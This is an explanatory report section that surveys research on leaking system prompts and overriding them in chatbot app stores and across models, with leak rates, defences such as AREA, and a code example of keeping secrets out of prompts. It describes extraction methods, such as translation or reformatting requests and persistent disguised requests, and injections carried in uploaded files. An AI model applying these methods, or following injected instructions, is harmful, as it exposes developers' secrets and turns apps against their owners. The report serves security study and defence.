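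CVE totals cannot show how common prompt flaws are across all software. The 29 records leave out private tools, unreported flaws and injections filed under another weakness, and they include several flaws that have little to do with how a prompt was built. To estimate a rate, researchers must examine every program in a sample, including those without flaws, as Wang, Hou and colleagues did with their 13,392 workflows.

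## What audits of app stores show about system prompts

Researchers can test every app they sample from a chatbot store because anyone can send messages to the apps listed there. The best-known store, OpenAI's GPT Store, offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that developers have set up with instructions, files and tools. Audits of these stores test the common assumption that the system prompt stays hidden from users, and that developers can therefore keep secrets in it or use it to control what each user may do.

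The assumption can fail through a leak, where a user obtains the text of the system prompt, or an override, where the model stops following it. The shoe shop's bot may keep obeying its instructions after a customer gets it to recite them. A customer can also override the instructions without reading them, for example by getting the bot to write a school essay. Many audits count both leaks and overrides as "vulnerabilities", although their rates differ a great deal.

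The developer's mistake is putting something in the prompt that is unsafe to reveal. As with MITRE's joke-telling bot, the leak itself is not a prompt construction flaw.

### Leaks in 1,200 apps

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 apps from each of six stores: the GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the stores of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They gathered known requests for extracting system prompts from open-source security communities and sent each request ten times.

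The researchers had no original prompts to compare with the replies, so they asked the developers they could reach whether the text was genuine. For the other apps, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers confirmed it separately. The developers' answers are stronger evidence, because a model could also produce consistent replies from the app's name and purpose alone.

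Yang and colleagues labeled the stores A to F to avoid identifying them:

| Store | Apps that leaked, of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 (89 percent) leaked, compared with 73 percent of the website chatbots described earlier. The gap between stores D and F is too large to be chance, but the stores are identified only by letter, so readers can't tell which one did better. An app counted as leaking if any of a range of requests worked, so these figures don't measure how often a single request works.

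Every leaked prompt contained the app's task instructions and rules. Some contained more:

| Also in the prompt | Share of leaking apps |
|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% |
| Text from the app's private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private server addresses | 1.6% |
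| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

About 17 apps, or 1.6 percent, had credentials in their system prompts. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had included a key for the mapping service Amap so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense.

### The GPT Store since 2024

Leaks in the GPT Store are not new. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, cite a 2024 audit in which nearly 90 percent of GPTs exposed their configuration. They ran their own tests too, as did Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, and Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*:

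| Audit | Date | GPTs tested for leaks | Requests tried | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Tested July to October 2024 | 10,000 | Several, increasingly disguised | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Published May 2025 | About 4,650 | One | 92.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Published December 2025 | About 96, all top-ranked | One | 80.2% |

The audits differ in their samples and in the effort spent on extracting prompts, so the falling rates are not good evidence of improvement. Wu and colleagues tried other techniques on the 19 GPTs that had not leaked their prompts after a basic request, and the most effective one worked on 16 of them. Together, the basic request and that technique extracted prompts from at least 93 of about 96 GPTs.

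Ogundoyin and colleagues say they analyzed 14,904 GPTs, but their counts by category cover only about 4,650, of which 4,318 leaked their system prompts. The totals differ partly because they tested only 200 GPTs from each of two categories, "Other" and uncategorised. The sample is still large, and the leak rate varied little between categories, from 88.5 percent for image generation to 95.3 percent for programming. Less popular GPTs tended to leak more often, but popular ones leaked too.

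Wei and colleagues checked their leaks more thoroughly. OpenAI starts every GPT's instructions with the same sentence, so they first looked for that sentence in the reply. They then repeated the extraction on 500 GPTs and got nearly identical text for most of them. For 50 GPTs whose instructions had been harder to extract, they built copies from the extracted text and asked each copy and its original the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the copies' answers scored 0.81 against the originals', while two answers from the same original scored 0.83. This is strong evidence that the extracted text was close to the real instructions.

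### Whether telling the model to keep quiet helps

In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52 percent of the apps that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. Such instructions often fail, but the study cannot show whether they reduce leaks, because the researchers could not see how many of the apps that did not leak had one.

Wei and colleagues tested 10,000 GPTs, of which 2,157 had defensive instructions. The simplest requests made 77.5 percent of those leak and, by subtraction, all 7,843 of the others. Defensive instructions thus stopped the simplest requests about a fifth of the time, though the comparison is rough because the researchers appear to have counted the few GPTs that never leaked as defended. Longer instructions did better, especially if they listed examples of extraction requests and gave the model a fixed refusal. But more persistent or disguised requests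 recovered most of the remaining prompts, and only 2.5 percent of the defended GPTs revealed nothing.

To explain why such instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked at attention, the signal that Sightline also uses. They measured how a model divides its attention between the defensive instruction and the attacker's request:

```
share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)
```

Here `A_def` is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to each token of the instruction, and `A_adv` is the same for the request. The share tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, even for the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift". The request's tokens match what the model is about to write slightly better than the instruction's tokens do, and the softmax function, which turns these match scores into attention weights, amplifies the difference.

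Their defence, AREA, adds a "soft prompt" after the defensive instruction. This is a short series of vectors that the model processes like tokens but that don't correspond to words. Training adjusts the vectors, without changing the model, to meet three goals:

1. The first token of the reply gives more attention to the defensive instruction.
2. The model gives the fixed refusal when someone tries to extract the prompt.
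3. Answers to ordinary questions stay close to what they were before.

Yang and colleagues compared AREA with other defences using 50 public system prompts and 200 attacks per model. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
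| PromptKeeper, which checks replies for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which also replaces the readable prompt | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA offers the best compromise here, and preparing it took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end GPU. The result doesn't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because the training also directly teaches the model to refuse. A platform that runs its own model could use AREA, but a developer using a closed model through an API generally could not, because the soft prompt has to be given to the model as vectors.

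AREA also weakened under a persistent attacker. Yang and colleagues refined attacks over 90 rounds, choosing the best by comparing each reply with the true prompt. The replies' similarity in meaning to the prompt rose to about 0.67, roughly what the models had scored with only a written instruction. A real attacker would not have the true prompt. The replies were mostly paraphrases rather than exact copies, though a paraphrase may be enough for a competitor or an attacker.

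### A secret code in 363 models

Store audits test whole apps, often without knowing which model each app uses. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested the models themselves, using 363 listed on 6 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one API. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. This order is a very simple access rule, so the test covers both secrecy and enforcement of access rules.

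An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code through ordinary user messages. It succeeded at least once on 296 models, or 86 percent of those it could test, and failed on 50. It could not test the other 17, for example because they produce only audio.

Many successful requests asked the model to translate, reformat or otherwise transform its instructions instead of asking for the code. The system prompt specifically prohibited revealing the code through translation, but 116 models did so in response to the first technique the agent tried.

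About half of the 50 models that didn't leak were from OpenAI, including every tested model from GPT-5.5 onward. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 didn't leak either, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5 didn't leak but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.4 also leaked, although it had kept the system's rule in 98 percent of the fixed conflicts that McCauley and colleagues tested. A high score on fixed tests doesn't rule out a leak, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

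The best models' resistance seems real, since about 2,700 conversations with the hardest models late in the campaign produced only one more capture. App stores may therefore leak less as they adopt newer models, but these results don't show by how much. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies of the code, so a model that paraphrased all its other instructions would still count as having resisted. The code was also meaningless, and a model might handle something labeled as a password differently.

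### Leaks and overrides occur at different rates

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested whether GPTs would adopt a persona that ignores all rules. Only 6 percent did, whereas 93 percent leaked their system prompts, so getting an app to reveal its instructions is much easier than getting it to ignore them all. Their main finding, that over 95 percent of GPTs lack adequate protection, combines the results of seven tests. Some of these, such as requests for phishing emails, are jailbreaks, which measure OpenAI's safety training more than the developer's prompt.

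Wu and colleagues separately tested whether GPTs would use tools in ways the researchers considered against OpenAI's rules, such as creating a violent picture or listing the system's root folder. A direct request worked on 33 to 48 percent of GPTs, depending on the tool. The average rate rose to 92 percent when the request was in an open document and 95 percent when it was in an uploaded file.

These last two figures need careful interpretation because the researchers also told the GPT to follow the instructions in the document or file, whereas a real indirect injection has to work without the user's help. The figures do show that a user can get past the checks on their own messages by moving a request into a file.

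The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Cui and colleagues tested 30 system prompts from public GPTs and seven standard laboratory tasks, such as spam detection. They describe these 37 targets as real-world applications, but they ran them on their own copies or API connections and did not test any live app. They combined each target with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack wordings, for a total of 143,745 queries.

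Real prompts were easier to override than laboratory tasks. On Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time against real prompts and 12 percent against laboratory tasks. On GPT-5-mini, from 2025, the rates were 28 and 7 percent. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to how open-ended the prompts are. A "virtual girlfriend" bot followed the injected task over 60 percent of the time, while a spam detector that may answer only "spam" or "not spam" did so about 6 percent of the time.

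Some of these successful attacks may not be overrides, because the attack text came directly after the user's own request, and a general chatbot that answers an extra question may be doing its job. But the gap between real prompts and laboratory tasks also appeared for harmful tasks, which no app should carry out. With simple attack wordings, harmful tasks succeeded 17 percent of the time against real prompts and 10 percent against laboratory tasks, averaged over three models from 2024. Tests on narrow tasks therefore probably understate the risk to real apps, though by less than the overall figures suggest.

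### Whether a leak matters if the prompt holds no secrets

About 98 percent of the leaking apps that Yang and colleagues found had no passwords in their prompts, so a developer could argue that those leaks were harmless. OWASP already advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note. Volunteers on GitHub have published prompts extracted from more than 30 well-known products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin.

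The usual argument for keeping system prompts secret is that a leaked prompt helps an attacker plan. It can reveal which tools the model has, what parameters they take and which requests the model will refuse. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the code editor Windsurf, where an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to steal configuration files by misusing a tool that reads web addresses. The hidden GitHub messages that named a coding agent's actual tools show that attackers do look for such details.

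It is unclear how much reading a system prompt helps attackers. None of these audits compared attacks made with and without knowledge of the prompt, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure how useful a leak is. In the Windsurf case, the underlying fault was a poorly protected tool. Hiding the prompt might only have delayed the fault's discovery, since attackers can often ask an app about its tools directly. When Wu and colleagues asked GPTs for details of their tools and files, every attempt succeeded, covering 40 custom tools and 24 files.

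Copying is a clearer harm. The copies Wei and colleagues made behaved almost like the originals, so if a developer's whole product is a prompt, a user can copy it after one conversation. They also found 12 pairs of GPTs from different developers with practically identical instructions, though this doesn't show who copied whom or whether a leak was involved.

Leaked system prompts can also benefit users. Of the 1,568 GPTs in Wei and colleagues' study that connected to outside services, 738 collected users' queries, which may contain personal information. The researchers compared the extracted instructions with the data each service requested and identified eight GPTs that collected personal details they didn't need, mostly email addresses. Users could not easily have discovered this while the instructions were hidden.

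Vendors disagree about how serious leaks are. All six acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a severity, and both chose medium. OpenAI's policy is that model safety issues fit poorly in a bug bounty program because they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly.

For security, the argument that leaks are harmless is sound only if the program enforces its own limits. Suppose the shoe shop wants its bot to track parcels and to tell employees, but not customers, the wholesale price:

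```python
# Flawed: the prompt holds the key and the access rule
system = (f"Track parcels with the courier key {COURIER_KEY}. "
          f"The wholesale price is {product.wholesale}. "
          "Tell this price only to employees.")

# Corrected: the program keeps the key and applies the rule
system = "To track a parcel, reply with the order number."
if session.user.is_employee:
    system += f" The wholesale price is {product.wholesale}."
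```

In the corrected version, the program checks that the order belongs to the customer, then contacts the courier itself. The model never receives the key, and receives the price only when the person asking is allowed to know it. A customer who extracts this prompt learns that the bot can track parcels by order number, which the shop would tell them anyway.
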